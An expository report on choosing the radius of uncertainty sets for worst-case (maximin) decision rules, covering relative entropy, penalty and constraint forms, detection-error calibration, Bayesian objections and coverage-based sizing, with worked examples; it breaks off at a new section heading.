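# Choosing how conservative decision rules should be when the objective is uncertain

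## Worst-case decision rules and the parameter that sets their caution

A decision rule is a procedure that maps what someone knows to an action. The textbook rule, maximising expected utility, assigns a probability and a value to every possible outcome of each action and picks the action with the highest average value. Its answer is only as good as those probabilities. Robust decision rules are meant for people who have a best guess at the probabilities but don't fully trust it. The decision maker starts with that best guess, called the *baseline model*, and surrounds it with an *uncertainty set* of other models that might be true instead. They then pick the action whose result under the least favourable model in the set is best. The method has roots in engineering, where it is called robust control. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) describes uses of it in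 pricing financial assets and designing economic policy.

Such a rule is more cautious when the set is larger. With a small set, it picks nearly the same action as the best guess would, while with a very large one it refuses almost any gamble. Someone has to choose the set's size, which is called its *radius*.

### Risk, and not knowing the probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they aren't. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows why the difference matters for choice. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can account for that. Preferring the first urn for a bet on red implies that red has less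 than an even chance in the second. Preferring it for a bet on black implies the same of black, but the two chances must add up to one.

A set of probabilities can account for it. Suppose someone thinks the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, and judges each bet by its worst case. A bet on red then has a 0.4 chance of winning, a bet on black also has 0.4, and either bet on the first urn has 0.5. This is the rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, put on a formal footing in 1989. If C is the set of probability distributions and u the utility function, an option f gets the score

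min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

and the decision maker takes the option with the highest score. This report calls the rule *maximin*, and calls an uncertainty set whose members are probability distributions an *ambiguity set*.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Most are ordinary, such as that the person can rank any two options and that the ranking is transitive. Two others matter most to the derivation. Under "certainty-independence", mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses their order, whereas classical expected utility theory requires this for a mixture with any third option. Under "uncertainty aversion", a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as well as either. The urns show why a person might prefer the mixture. Someone who tosses a fair coin and bets on red if it lands heads and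 black if it lands tails will win half the time whatever is in the urn, so this mixture scores 0.5, while each bet alone scored 0.4.

Their theorem establishes that anyone whose preferences meet the conditions chooses as if they had a utility function and a closed, convex set C of distributions, and scored every option by its minimum expected utility over C. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. Because the theorem derives the set from preferences, it can't tell someone without settled preferences which set to use. A single distribution would satisfy the conditions, and so would the set of all distributions. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, started from this gap and proposed to fill it by asking which alternatives a statistician with limited data could distinguish from the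 baseline.

What belongs in the set depends on the kind of uncertainty. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, divide Knight's uncertainty into ambiguity, which is not knowing how much weight to give each of several models, and misspecification, which is not knowing how a model's own probabilities are wrong. A forecaster who is unsure how much to trust each of two climate models faces ambiguity, and one who suspects that both models leave something out faces misspecification. Both call for a measure of how far an alternative is from the baseline.

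### Measuring the distance

The usual measure is *relative entropy*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Let π be the baseline probability of some state of the world and π̂ its probability under an alternative model. The ratio m = π̂/π is the likelihood ratio. Relative entropy is the average of its logarithm, with the average taken under the alternative:

relative entropy = Σ π̂ log(π̂/π) = E[m log m]

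where E is an average under the baseline. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. In statistical terms, it is the evidence that one observation supplies, on average, against the baseline when the alternative is true.

Relative entropy isn't symmetric. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online lecture on these methods, takes a baseline that gives an event a 1 per cent chance and an alternative that gives it 90 per cent, and computes a relative entropy of 3.82. Swapping the two models gives about 2.22. Relative entropy is also infinite whenever the alternative gives positive probability to something the baseline rules out, so an ambiguity set with any finite radius excludes such alternatives. A larger radius can therefore protect against wrong probabilities, but not against outcomes missing from the baseline model.

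The relative entropy between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by δ is δ²/(2σ²). This formula is enough for the example below.

### Two ways to hold the adversary back

We can picture the worst case as the work of an adversary who sees which action the decision maker picks, then chooses the probabilities that make it turn out worst. Without some limit, the adversary would always put all the probability on the worst outcome. There are two standard limits.

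One form is a hard constraint. The adversary may choose any model whose relative entropy from the baseline is at most a radius η. In a small example from QuantEcon, consumption is 2 or 1 with equal probability, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and η is 0.25. The adversary goes to the limit of the constraint and cuts the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to about 0.16. This form fits the maximin rule directly, since the models within η of the baseline make up the set C. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) explains that connection for problems that unfold over time.

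The other limit is a price. The adversary may choose any model at all, but pays θ for each unit of relative entropy. This θ is the *robustness penalty*. A high price keeps the adversary close to the baseline, so a small θ means more caution. Writing U for the utility of the chosen action, which varies from state to state, the adversary solves

minimise E[mU] + θ E[m log m], subject to E[m] = 1

The solution takes three lines. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero in each state gives U + θ log m + θ + λ = 0, where λ is the multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to one. So log m equals −U/θ plus a constant, and the constant has to be the one that makes m average to one:

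m = exp(−U/θ) / E[exp(−U/θ)]

Taking logarithms and multiplying through by θ shows that U + θ log m equals −θ log E[exp(−U/θ)] in every state. Its average under the adversary's model is therefore that same number, which is the penalised value of the action:

−θ log E[exp(−U/θ)]

Under the formula for m, the adversary shifts probability from high-utility states to low-utility ones, exponentially in utility, and a smaller θ makes the tilt steeper. QuantEcon describes this with a borrowed phrase, "a statistical version of Murphy's law".

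When U is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalised value is exactly μ − σ²/(2θ). For other distributions, the value also depends on the skew and the tails, and a long tail of bad outcomes lowers it further. If that tail is heavy enough, the expectation inside the logarithm is infinite and the penalised value is minus infinity. This happens, for instance, when losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 2 and θ is 2 or below. The rule can therefore stop giving usable answers when θ is too small.

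Engineers in the 1970s and 1980s used the same expression in an older theory that has no adversary. It described a "risk-sensitive" decision maker, who trusts the baseline completely but dislikes variation more than the utility function already implies. Choices alone can't distinguish this person from one who doubts the model. This matters when choosing θ, because a value that looks reasonable as distrust of a model might look bizarre as risk aversion, or the other way round.

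### A safe option and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses between two options, with utility equal to the payoff. The safe option pays 1 for certain. The risky option's payoff is normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 1 and an uncertain mean, estimated at 1.5. If that estimate is right, the risky option's expected utility is higher by 0.5.

Applied to a normal distribution, the exponential tilt leaves the standard deviation alone and moves the mean down. Under the constraint, then, the adversary's whole problem is how far to lower the mean. Lowering it by δ uses up δ²/(2σ²) of relative entropy, so the allowance η runs out at δ = σ√(2η), and the worst-case mean is

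μ − σ√(2η) = 1.5 − √(2η)

The risky option's worst-case value equals the safe payoff of 1 when η = 0.125. The decision maker chooses the risky option if the radius is smaller than that and the safe option if it is larger. Under the penalty, the decision maker compares 1 with 1.5 − 1/(2θ), and so chooses the risky option when θ is above 1 and the safe option when it is below 1.

The two flip points describe different adversaries. The penalised value is the worst-case mean plus the adversary's penalty, so it is higher than the worst-case mean unless the two models coincide. At θ = 1 the adversary lowers the mean by σ²/θ, to 0.5, and the penalty of 0.5 brings the penalised value to 1. At θ = 2 the adversary lowers the mean only to 1, as under η = 0.125. Each row of the table pairs a radius with the θ that leads to the same worst-case model.

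| Radius η | Worst-case mean | Choice under the constraint | Matching θ | Penalised value | Choice under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | risky | infinite | 1.50 | risky |
| 0.02 | 1.30 | risky | 5 | 1.40 | risky |
| 0.125 | 1.00 | tie | 2 | 1.25 | risky |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | safe | 1 | 1.00 | tie |
| 1.125 | 0.00 | safe | 0.67 | 0.75 | safe |

The options, the estimate of 1.5 and the data are the same in every row, so within either form of the rule, the choice depends only on the parameter.

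A Bayesian might replace the worst-case rule with an average over a probability distribution for the uncertain mean. If that distribution is centred on 1.5, the average is still 1.5, so the Bayesian takes the risky option however wide the distribution is. Maximin's caution therefore has to come from something other than averaging, and people disagree about whether to add it. The case for adding it is that the distribution over means may be no more trustworthy than the original estimate. Defenders can also say that the robust choice isn't incoherent by Bayesian standards. Hansen and Sargent show that, under fairly general conditions, the robust rule is also the best rule for someone who sincerely believes the worst-case model.

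But they warn against treating that model as an actual belief, because it depends on the action under consideration. At the same radius of 0.125, someone receiving the risky amount guards against a mean of 1, while someone who had promised to pay it out would guard against a mean of 2, and no one can believe both means are correct.

### How the penalty and the radius correspond

For any one option, the constraint and the penalty describe the same problem. The penalty coefficient θ is the Lagrange multiplier on the entropy constraint, which is the rate at which the adversary's maximum damage increases with η. In the normal case, η = σ²/(2θ²), so a fixed θ corresponds to a different radius η for options with different σ.

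So the two forms can rank options differently. Suppose η = 0.125 and θ = 2, which match for the risky option above, and a second, riskier option has a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 3. The constraint deducts half the standard deviation, so the riskier option scores 1.3 and ranks above the original, which scores 1.0. The penalty deducts a quarter of the variance, so the riskier option scores 0.55 and ranks below both the original, at 1.25, and the safe payoff of 1.

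The constraint and the penalty also differ over small stakes. Suppose the decision maker can take any fraction s of the risky option and keep the rest in the safe one. The constraint's result doesn't depend on s, so if η is above 0.125, it rejects even a hundredth of the gamble. The penalty accepts any fraction smaller than θ, because the variance shrinks faster than the expected gain as s falls. The constrained rule treats the estimate as equally reliable at every stake, though this can look inflexible when it means turning down tiny bets at good odds.

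In the lecture slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences*, Hansen and Sargent (2016) are mainly interested in the constraint and use the penalty as a tool for computing it, because the penalised problem is easier to solve. They guess a θ, solve the problem, work out how much relative entropy the adversary used, and try another θ until that figure equals the chosen η. They care more about η because it has a meaning apart from the problem at hand, through its link to how well data can separate two models, whereas there is no natural way to pick θ without knowing the utility function and the options. Relative entropy is also a pure number, while θ is in units of utility, so restating the payoffs in pence instead of pounds multiplies the right θ by a hundred and leaves η unchanged.

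Even η involves hidden choices. In a problem with many periods, it becomes a budget that the adversary uses over time, and Hansen and Sargent discount that use at the same rate as utility. Without this discounting, the adversary uses up the budget early, and the decision maker becomes less cautious over the years for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

### Too little and too much

When the radius η is zero, the set contains only the baseline, and the rule is ordinary expected-utility maximisation. An infinite θ has the same effect. When the radius is very large, the rule ignores nearly everything the decision maker knows. With a finite list of outcomes, once η reaches log(1/p), where p is the baseline probability of the worst outcome, the adversary can move all the probability onto that outcome. The rule then values every option at its worst possible result, regardless of the baseline probabilities.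 This threshold is 2.3 for a one-in-ten outcome and only 13.8 for a one-in-a-million outcome.

With the normal payoff, the worst-case value has no lower bound. Once η is a little over half a million, the rule prefers a certain loss of 1,000 to a gamble with an estimated mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Hansen and Sargent caution that attending only to bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that perform poorly in more normal conditions, while attending only to best guesses ignores adverse possibilities that deserve some thought. They present this as a trade-off, and the decision maker sets the balance by choosing η.

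More caution does not always mean doing less. In the example, it favours the safe option because the safe payoff is certain by assumption. Waiting often has uncertain harms of its own, and Hansen and Sargent reject the idea that admitting uncertainty should always make policy more passive. If the worst case is worse under delay than under action, a larger radius is a reason to act sooner.

### Doubt about the objective

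*Objective uncertainty* is doubt about what should be maximised, whereas the doubt so far has been about how the world works. Two people might agree exactly on what the risky option will lead to and disagree about whether that is worth 1.5 or 0.5. A similar doubt can arise for an AI system trained against a reward model, which scores its outputs by imitating human or AI judgements, even when the consequences of its actions are clear. The maximin rule is easy to restate for this case as choosing the action whose lowest value across the candidate objectives is highest. Hansen and Sargent allow for something like this, since in their set-up utility may depend on the same unknown parameter as the probabilities do. They add that this is arguably shorthand for some future consequence that the model leaves out. That reading suits a firm unsure what its stock will sell for next year, because the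 price will eventually be known, but it suits a moral disagreement less well. The radius is harder to carry over than the rule, because relative entropy measures how differently two models predict the data. Two objectives can rank every action in opposite orders while going with exactly the same predictions, in which case the relative entropy between them is zero.

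## Setting the size by what past data could detect

When the doubt is about how the world works, the decision maker's past data can help set the radius. The decision maker has little reason to guard against alternatives to the baseline that would almost certainly have produced data unlike the real data, but can't dismiss, based on this evidence, alternatives that would have produced much the same data.

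The idea came from a criticism of rational expectations, the standard assumption in macroeconomics that the people inside a model know the true probabilities. Economists usually defend the assumption by arguing that, with enough data, people would have noticed any mistake. Anderson and colleagues reply that this gives people an infinite history, while economists have only a few decades of data and can't settle which model is right. They propose putting people in the same position as economists by discarding the models that a finite record would rule out and looking for decisions that work acceptably under the rest.

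### The procedure

The method is based on a statistical test between two models. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* (Hansen, Sargent and Wang, 2002) gives the computation below.

1. Pick a value of the robustness penalty θ and solve the decision problem, which also gives the worst-case model.
2. Simulate many samples from the baseline model, each with T observations, where T is the length of the available record.
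3. Work out how likely each sample is under both models. A likelihood-ratio test picks the model that makes the sample more likely. Count how often it wrongly picks the worst-case model, and call this frequency p_A.
4. Simulate samples from the worst-case model, and count how often the test wrongly picks the baseline. Call this p_B.
5. Average the two error rates to get p(θ) = ½(p_A + p_B), the *detection-error probability*.
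6. Repeat with other values of θ until p(θ) equals a level chosen in advance.

If the two models are identical, the test does no better than a coin toss and p is 0.5. As the models become more different, p falls towards zero. A smaller θ lets the adversary go further from the baseline, which lowers p. A threshold of 0.1 is therefore more cautious than one of 0.2, because it allows alternatives that are easier to detect.

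### How much data the risky option needs

The earlier choice between a safe payoff of 1 and a risky option with an estimated mean of 1.5 is simple enough to work out without simulation. Suppose the record consists of T independent payoffs from the risky option, and the worst-case model lowers the mean by δ. Since the two models have the same standard deviation σ, the test picks whichever mean is closer to the sample average. It makes a mistake when the sample average strays from the true mean by more than δ/2 in the direction of the other one. The standard deviation of the sample average is σ/√T, so the chance of a mistake is the same under either model:

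p = Φ(−δ√T / (2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

A shift of 0.5 is enough to overturn the risky choice under the constraint. Since σ is 1, the detection-error probability for that shift after T observations is Φ(−0.25√T). This is 0.21 with 10 observations and 0.13 with 20, and it first falls below 0.10 at 27. Someone who guards against every shift with a detection-error probability of at least 0.10 therefore takes the safe option until they have 27 observations, then switches to the risky one. With a threshold of 0.20, they switch at 12.

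The formula also gives the radius directly. A shift of δ uses relative entropy of δ²/(2σ²) per observation, so

η = 2z²/T

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. It is 1.28 for p = 0.10 and 0.84 for p = 0.20. Doubling the data halves the radius, while halving the allowed shift in the mean takes four times as much data.

| Observations | Worst-case mean at p = 0.10 | Choice | Worst-case mean at p = 0.20 | Choice |
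|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | safe | 0.97 | safe |
| 20 | 0.93 | safe | 1.12 | risky |
| 27 | 1.01 | risky | 1.18 | risky |
| 100 | 1.24 | risky | 1.33 | risky |

These choices use the constraint, and the penalty can lead to a different choice even when it is calibrated the same way. For example, with 20 observations and p = 0.10, the matching θ is 1.74 and the penalised value of the risky option is 1.21, so the risky option is better under the penalty, but not under the constraint, which leads to the safe option.

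### A bound for harder problems

In models where the probabilities change over time, the error rate usually has no simple formula. Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound that goes back to the statistician Herman Chernoff. Let ℓ be the log likelihood of a sample under the worst-case model minus its log likelihood under the baseline. The test picks the worst-case model when ℓ is positive. If the baseline is true, the chance of an error is the chance that ℓ is positive. If the worst-case model is true, it is the chance that ℓ is negative, which we can also compute from baseline samples by weighting each one by its likelihood ratio, exp(ℓ). Adding the two and halving gives

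p = ½ E[min(exp(ℓ), 1)]

where E is an average under the baseline. For any number a between 0 and 1, the smaller of s and 1 is never more than s to the power a. So p is at most ½ E[exp(aℓ)], which is easier to calculate. In the normal case, this equals ½ exp(−T a(1−a)δ²/(2σ²)). The bound is tightest at a = ½, where it becomes

p ≤ ½ exp(−T δ²/(8σ²))

The rate in the exponent is the *Chernoff entropy*, δ²/(8σ²), where δ is the mean shift per period and σ is the standard deviation. It is a quarter of the relative entropy.

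The bound can be well above the actual error probability. In the example, the Chernoff entropy is 0.03125 per observation, so at 27 observations the bound is about 0.22, while the actual probability is just under 0.10. Someone who mistook the bound for the probability would keep guarding against the 0.5 shift until they had 52 observations. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations per quarter over 200 quarters of data, Anderson and colleagues found a bound of 0.184 and an actual probability of 0.079. They call the bounds weak but note that the bounds follow the same pattern as the actual probabilities.

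Chernoff entropy is also useful when the decision maker wants to guard against particular alternatives rather than every model within some distance of the baseline. A central bank might worry only that growth is slower than its estimate, or that slumps last longer. When the rate is constant, the bound's half-life, the time it takes to halve, is log 2 divided by the Chernoff entropy, or about 22 observations for the 0.5 shift. The bank can list specific alternatives, compute a half-life for each, and keep the ones that would take too long to rule out. In models whose behaviour depends on current conditions, the rate varies too, so an alternative might be easy to detect in a boom but hard in a recession.

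Some errors are much easier to detect than others. With minute-by-minute prices, a statistician can soon measure volatility accurately, but the average growth rate stays uncertain for decades. In the continuous-time models that Anderson and colleagues study, the adversary can shift averages but not volatilities, because any change in volatility would be obvious immediately. They add that real data come at intervals, so the contrast is weaker in practice.

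The frequency of rare events is also hard to learn. Suppose disasters average one per century under the baseline and three under an alternative, and the record covers a hundred years. The likelihood-ratio test picks the higher rate if the record contains two or more disasters. It is wrong 26 per cent of the time when the true rate is one and 20 per cent of the time when it is three, so p is 0.23. This is above even the less cautious threshold of 0.20, so a planner with a century of records should prepare for three times the estimated number of disasters.

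### What economists have found with it

In most applications, researchers ask whether fear of a wrong model could explain asset prices. Shares have historically returned more than safe assets, by a margin that is hard to explain by ordinary risk aversion. In US data, investors have earned about 0.25 of extra return per quarter for each unit of standard deviation. Anderson and colleagues show that doubt about the model adds to this reward by an amount equal to the worst-case shift, measured in standard deviations. They call this addition the market price of model uncertainty.

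With 200 quarters of data, a price of 0.12 corresponds to a detection-error probability of 0.198, and a price of 0.18 to one of 0.102. For a price of 0.40, investors would have to fear a model that the test would confuse with the baseline only 0.2 per cent of the time. Thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20 therefore allow doubt to account for roughly half to three quarters of the 0.25. In a second model, where households save against fluctuating income, the same thresholds allow slightly less. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a plausible amount of doubt explains a substantial part of the premium on shares, but not all.

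Hansen and colleagues used detection errors to compare two versions of the saving model. Income has a long-lasting part and a short-lived part. Households see both parts in the original version, but in the new one they see only the total and have to infer the parts. With θ held at about 13,300 and preferences unchanged, hiding the parts raised the price of uncertainty over four quarters from 0.24 to 0.39. This increase alone does not show that hidden information makes investors demand much more compensation for uncertainty.

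But the detection-error probability also fell, from 0.26 to 0.15, so households in the second version were guarding against a model that was easier to rule out. With θ set to 20,000, the second version had a detection-error probability of 0.25 and a price of 0.25, both close to the original version's figures, so most of the apparent effect of hiding information came from holding θ fixed.

Hansen and Sargent apply the method to a model by the economist Laurence Ball, in which a central bank tries to stabilise inflation and output. With 142 observations, the detection-error probability is 0.1 when θ is about 11.8 (−1/θ = −0.085).

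*Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (Pouzo and Presno, 2015) studies lending to Argentina. Before defaulting in 2001, the country paid about 8.15 percentage points more than the risk-free rate on its bonds. When lenders in the model trust their forecasts of Argentine output, and the model is set to produce the historical default rate of 3 per cent a year, the premium is only 5.01 points. When lenders distrust those forecasts, the model matches the 8.15 points without more frequent defaults. On average, these lenders act as if the chance of default in the next quarter were 2.2 per cent, rather than the 0.9 per cent their forecasts imply.

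Pouzo and Presno report a detection-error probability of 0.313 for these lenders. They simulated samples of 240 quarters so that the figure would be comparable with earlier papers, but their Argentine data cover only 74. If errors decline with sample size as they do in the normal example, the probability at 74 quarters would be about 0.39. The same extrapolation gives a probability of 0.20 at about 715 quarters, close to the roughly 700 that Pouzo and Presno found by simulation.

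| Model | Length of sample | θ | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's monetary policy model | 142 | 11.8 | 0.10 |
| Saving, both parts of income visible | 107 | 13,300 | 0.26 |
| Saving, only total income visible | 107 | 13,300 | 0.15 |
| Lending to Argentina | 240 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

θ is in units of utility, so its values differ by a factor of more than 20,000 and don't show which decision maker is the most cautious. The detection-error probabilities are at least on a common scale.

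They also mean that distrust of a model is calibrated differently from risk aversion, even though the two can lead to identical choices in any one setting. Anderson and colleagues argue that someone who reads 1/θ as a taste for avoiding risk should keep it fixed when the economy changes, since tastes presumably don't depend on the data. Someone who reads it as distrust should adjust it to keep the detection errors reasonable. The reading also matters for policy. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on a 2009 paper by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, explains that modest doubts can have the same effect on asset prices as very high risk aversion. If so, high premiums may reflect how much people would gain from better knowledge of the economy more than how much they would gain from smoothing out booms and recessions.

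### Where 10 to 20 per cent comes from

The procedure needs a threshold, and economists commonly accept detection-error probabilities of 0.1 or 0.2. These figures have little support. Hansen and colleagues propose only to set p(θ) to "a reasonable number". Pouzo and Presno use 0.2 as their minimum and credit it to the 2009 paper by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent. They also report that three papers on asset-pricing puzzles needed values between 0.10 and 0.12 to explain the prices, and that the 2009 paper needed lower values to reach a standard benchmark for returns.

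So some of the numbers in use describe how much doubt a model must include to fit asset prices, not how much doubt is reasonable. If researchers lower the acceptable threshold whenever a model needs more doubt, the threshold no longer limits anything. The theory gives no reason to choose 0.10 over 0.15 or 0.20, and in the example that choice determines the action for anyone with between 12 and 26 observations. The range does have some intuitive appeal, since a test that is wrong one time in five is clearly a poor guide and one that is wrong one time in a hundred is a good one.

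### Other ways to use detection errors

Averaging the two error rates treats both mistakes as equally bad. A variant sets them separately, as scientists do when they plan an experiment. The decision maker chooses an acceptable chance of rejecting the baseline when it is true (the Type I error rate) and a desired chance of detecting an alternative when it is true (the power). The uncertainty set then contains the alternatives that a test with that Type I error rate would detect with less than the desired power. In the normal example, a Type I error rate of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent allow a shift of 2.49σ/√T, slightly less than the 2.56σ/√T allowed by p = 0.10. The decision maker would switch to the risky option at 25 observations instead of 27.

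T can also be the number of years the decision maker expects to keep using the baseline, in which case the size of the set depends on whether new data would reveal a mistake within that time. One reason to prefer this is that the past data were already used to estimate the baseline. But a long future horizon makes the set smaller even if the decision maker has almost no evidence today. That seems reasonable if the decision maker can change course later, but much less so if the decision is hard to reverse.

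*Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (Bonhomme and Weidner, 2018) applies the idea to estimation. Its estimator minimises the worst-case mean squared error over a neighbourhood of the researcher's preferred model, with the neighbourhood's size set by detection error. Suppose a researcher wants to know the effect of schooling on wages and suspects that ability affects both. Ordinary regression is precise but could be biased. An instrumental variable, meaning something that affects schooling and has no other connection to wages, can remove the bias but makes the estimate noisier.

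Bonhomme and Weidner's method gives the ordinary regression estimate when the neighbourhood has zero size, and the instrumental-variable estimate when the neighbourhood is very large and the instrument is informative enough. At sizes in between, it blends the two. In their theory, the neighbourhood shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, as the radius does in the example. This keeps bias and noise at comparable levels as data accumulate.

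They don't insist on a particular error probability. A researcher can compute the estimate for a range of error probabilities and see whether the conclusion changes. Decision makers could do the same. If they prefer the same action at 0.05 and at 0.30, the arbitrary choice of threshold doesn't matter much.

### What the test leaves out

The test compares only two models, both known to the decision maker in advance. In practice, a statistician who suspects that something is wrong, but doesn't know what, has to consider many alternatives at once and will usually need more data to find the right one. Hansen and colleagues suspect that their comparison misses this, and that allowing for more alternatives might make detection harder. If so, the usual calculation understates how much caution the data permit. Anderson and colleagues concede that the test is too simple in other ways. It assumes the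 two models are equally likely at the start, treats the two kinds of error alike, and requires a decision after a fixed amount of data, when a real investigator could wait for more. They still find the test useful as a limit on how much robustness is reasonable.

The worst-case model also depends on the decision. In the saving model, households are already well protected against brief drops in income, so the adversary concentrates on long-lasting ones. A lender with the same data and the same threshold might be hurt more by a single sharp fall in output. It is sensible for each to guard against the errors that would hurt them, but it makes p depend on both the model and the decision, so an analyst can't calibrate θ once from the data and use it for every choice.

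The test also does not focus on the part of the data that matters to the decision. Pouzo and Presno point out that their two models differ mainly at low levels of output, where default happens, while the likelihood ratio uses the whole distribution. They propose a second measure based on selected features of the distribution, so a researcher can check the range relevant to lenders.

This method also doesn't account for the stakes. The radius in the example depends on T and p, and would be the same whether a mistake cost a few pounds or bankrupted the decision maker. Someone could choose a lower p for more serious decisions, but they would have to justify that choice on grounds outside the detection test.

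The detection-error probability p also averages over samples that might have occurred, whereas the decision maker has one actual sample, so a p of 0.10 doesn't mean that the worst-case model has a 10 per cent chance of being true. Suppose the estimate of 1.5 is the average of that sample. At the edge of the set for p = 0.10, the data are then about 27 times as likely under the baseline as under the worst-case model, whatever the value of T. Someone who began with even odds between the two would, after seeing the data, give the worst case a probability of under 4 per cent. At p = 0.20, the ratio is about 4 to 1 and the probability is just under 20 per cent.

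### The Bayesian objection

This difference between being undetectable and being probable is central to the Bayesian case against maximin, which economists often call minimax because they state it in terms of losses. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1952 that a minimax decision is reasonable only if the decision maker considers the beliefs that would justify it reasonable. The economist Christopher Sims made a similar objection to robust control in 2001. He argued that working out the worst case can help reveal which beliefs a cautious policy depends on, but that the decision maker must then ask whether they hold those beliefs, and shouldn't adopt the policy just because it is best in the worst case.

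In the example, a Bayesian who had no strong opinion about the risky option's mean before seeing 20 payoffs averaging 1.5 would put the chance that the mean is below 1 at about 1.3 per cent. At a threshold of 0.10, the robust rule still picks the safe option. It gives up an expected gain of 0.5 to guard against a mean below 1, which the Bayesian considers very unlikely and which would probably lead to only a small loss.

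Defenders of robustness can reply that the 1.3 per cent itself comes from a model, which assumes that payoffs are normal and independent with a constant mean. If the mean drifts, or if bad payoffs tend to follow bad ones, 20 observations contain less information than the calculation implies. A Bayesian could add these possibilities to the model and assign them probabilities, but there is no obvious point at which to stop adding more. Hansen and colleagues describe a decision maker who doesn't know enough to combine all the alternatives into a single probability distribution, and for whom the worst-case model is only a by-product of planning.

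Another reply is that detection errors already provide some of the discipline that Good and Sims ask for. Djeutem and Kasa (2012), who apply robust methods to exchange rates, observe that a worst-case calculation needs a check against excessive pessimism, and detection errors provide one. Anderson and colleagues make the point by imagining a Bayesian who believes the worst-case model and acts on it. If the detection-error probability is high enough, this person would need more data than anyone has to discover that the baseline is better, so their belief isn't obviously foolish.

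The second reply only partly succeeds. Detection errors do limit pessimism, by excluding models that the evidence should have ruled out. But the robust rule still guards only against the remaining model with the worst result, and the test does not justify that choice. The first reply is stronger, but how persuasive it is depends on the problem. It is convincing for the growth of an economy over the next fifty years, where nobody can list the ways a model might fail. For a simple gamble whose payoffs are independent draws from a stable distribution, the Bayesian's argument is stronger.

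### Why the decision maker doesn't learn

In most of these models, the decision maker never uses new data to improve the baseline, which is odd in a theory based on what data can reveal. Anderson and colleagues defend this by arguing that a decision maker who discounts the future may as well treat the doubt as permanent. The alternatives that matter are so hard to detect that settling the question would take longer than the decision maker cares about.

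The strength of the argument depends on how much the decision maker discounts the future. If an alternative has a detection-error probability of 0.20 after 200 quarters, reducing it to 0.05 takes about 764 quarters in total, or 191 years, in the normal case. At a discount factor of 0.99 per quarter, a benefit that far away is worth about 0.05 per cent of its face value, and ignoring it is harmless. At 0.9971, the discount factor estimated in the saving model of Hansen and colleagues, the same benefit is still worth about 11 per cent, so a planner who gives future generations nearly equal weight has a good reason to learn.

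Refusing to learn is also harder to defend when information arrives quickly. With a threshold of 0.10, the person choosing between the safe and risky options needs only 27 observations to switch to the risky one. If they can watch other people's results, they will get there by waiting and recalculating the radius. But if they see the risky payoff only when they choose it, and they have 20 observations, they will take the safe option every time and never get another observation. Seven trials of the risky option would be enough to change the decision, but a rule based only on the worst case for the current choice leaves out the value of what those trials would reveal.

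Later work reintroduces learning. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) uses detection theory to calibrate two doubts together, one about how the economy evolves and the other about the probabilities a person assigns to things they can't observe, such as the economy's underlying growth rate. In models of this kind, people update those probabilities as data arrive, and the premium they demand for uncertainty can rise and fall with the news.

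## Setting the size by statistical coverage

A decision maker can size an uncertainty set the way statisticians size a confidence interval. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples. Similarly, an uncertainty set's *coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which the set contains the true distribution. The decision maker chooses a failure rate α, such as 5 per cent, and makes the set just large enough to have coverage 1 − α.

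*Distributionally robust optimisation*, a branch of operations research, applies the maximin rule to sets of distributions estimated from data. The uncertainty set is a ball around a baseline, usually the *empirical distribution*, which gives each of the n observations a probability of 1/n. Coverage is the standard justification for the ball's radius.

If the ball contains the true distribution, the true expected payoff of any action is at least its worst-case value over the ball. With 95 per cent coverage, this lower bound holds in at least 95 per cent of samples, whichever action the decision maker chooses. The action with the highest average in a sample often owes part of that average to luck, a problem known as the optimiser's curse. The bound allows for this because it holds for every action at once.

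### Relative-entropy balls

When the outcome has only k possible values, a classical test gives the radius. Let p̂ be the observed frequencies and P the true distribution. The likelihood-ratio statistic for testing P is 2n times the relative entropy between them. In large samples, it follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, so the ball has coverage 1 − α when

η = χ²(k−1, 1−α) / (2n)

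where χ²(k−1, 1−α) is the value that such a variable stays below with probability 1 − α.

Suppose an insurer sorts claims into 20 sizes and has records of 200 claims. With 19 degrees of freedom, the 95 per cent chi-squared value is 30.1, and the radius is 30.1/(2 × 200), or about 0.075.

The statistic averages under the observed frequencies, whereas the relative entropy defined earlier averages under the alternative. The two versions nearly agree when every claim size has occurred several times, but they differ greatly in how they treat sizes missing from the data. A size with a true probability of 0.5 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing among 200 claims. The earlier definition would then exclude every alternative that gives that size any probability, but under the test's version, a ball of radius 0.075 includes alternatives that give up to 7 per cent probability to unseen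 sizes.

### What a single decision needs

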